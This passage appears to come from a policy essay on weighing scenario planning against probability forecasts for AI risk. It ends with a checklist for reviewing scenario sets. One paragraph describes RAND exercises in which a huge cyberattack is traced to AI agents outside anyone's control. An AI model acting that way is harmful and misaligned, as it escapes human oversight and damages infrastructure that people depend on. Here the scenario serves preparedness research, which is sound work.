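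Numerical cutoffs can lead planners to overlook risks. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000. If officials badly underestimate a new danger, they leave it out of the assessment and nobody prepares for it.

Forecasters reply that planners can't avoid judging likelihood. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that a strategy will usually work in some scenarios but not others, so someone has to decide which are more likely. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately avoid weighting scenarios, but they rank each capability by the share of scenarios it helps in, which in effect gives every scenario the same probability.

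Numbers also let forecasters learn from their mistakes. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of 50 events can later check whether about ten of them happened, which would be impossible if the events were only described as "plausible". Millett presents the case for probabilities that openly include personal judgment, which at least lets others see and challenge them.

The Government Office for Science describes its scenarios for 2030 as not mutually exclusive, so a forecaster would have to redefine them before dividing 100% probability among them. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting an event both with and without a particular policy, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of the event whether the policy would change that chance.

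The planners are right about the early stages, when giving a future a low probability can end discussion of it before anyone has explored it. But once a government has to divide a budget among several dangers, it can't rank them without some view of how likely they are, so the forecasters are right at that stage. When the choice is between two plans, a threshold often satisfies both sides. The ministry can report that plan A makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of an unlisted future is below 8%, and officials can then debate whether it is that low instead of debating a precise forecast.

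### Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

The evidence that scenario exercises lead to better decisions is thin. In an experiment with management students, Meissner and Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. In 2015, Phadnis and colleagues reported field experiments in which experts judged long-term investments. The experts tended to favour an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had studied, and to prefer flexible options after studying several scenarios. Flexibility is often sensible under uncertainty, but neither study followed real decisions for long enough to see whether they turned out better. The field experiments also suggest that leaving a scenario out of an exercise can change which investment people prefer.

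Tetlock's experts became less accurate after working through many scenarios. They wouldn't necessarily have made worse decisions, since someone can overestimate a danger and still choose a sensible precaution. An exercise can therefore help people prepare while making their forecasts less accurate, so a study should measure both effects.

RAND's AI exercises show in more detail what decision-makers lack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario run four times with different participants, who played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. The officials at first didn't know who was responsible, then learned that it was AI agents outside anyone's control. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or AI. In another exercise, described in a second *Infinite Potential* report (Predd, Chessen and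 Smith, 2025), participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had.

Participants in the cyberattack exercise also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Both would help defenders regardless of who was responsible, even if the scenario had left out the actual attacker. The exercises show what people asked for under pressure, but without a comparison group they can't show whether taking part improved people's judgment. A better test would give similar teams the same time to prepare, let only half of them use scenarios, and then present all of them with a crisis that was in none of the scenarios.

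### Reviewing a scenario set

A reviewer can use five checks to judge a set of AI futures. The reviewer should first write down the decision the set is meant to inform, because a gap that couldn't change that decision can be addressed later.

1. **Scope exclusions.** Find everything the authors left out on purpose, including assumptions in annexes. If the decision depends on an excluded future, such as losing access to foreign AI, add it before using the set.
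2. **Discarded combinations.** Ask for the rejected combinations and the reason for each. Restore any that the authors dropped for being dull, inconvenient or unlikely if it would call for different preparations.
3. **The catch-all.** Check how much probability the authors reserved for "anything else" and how they chose the figure. If they gave no probabilities, calculate how likely the unlisted futures would have to be to change the decision, using several guesses about the losses.
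4. **A second team's list.** Have people from other fields write their own futures before they see the set. Compare the lists and test the plan against every new future that could make it fail.
5. **The revision trigger.** Look for observable signs, a fixed review date and the name of the person who must call the review. If any of these is missing, add it before adopting the plan.
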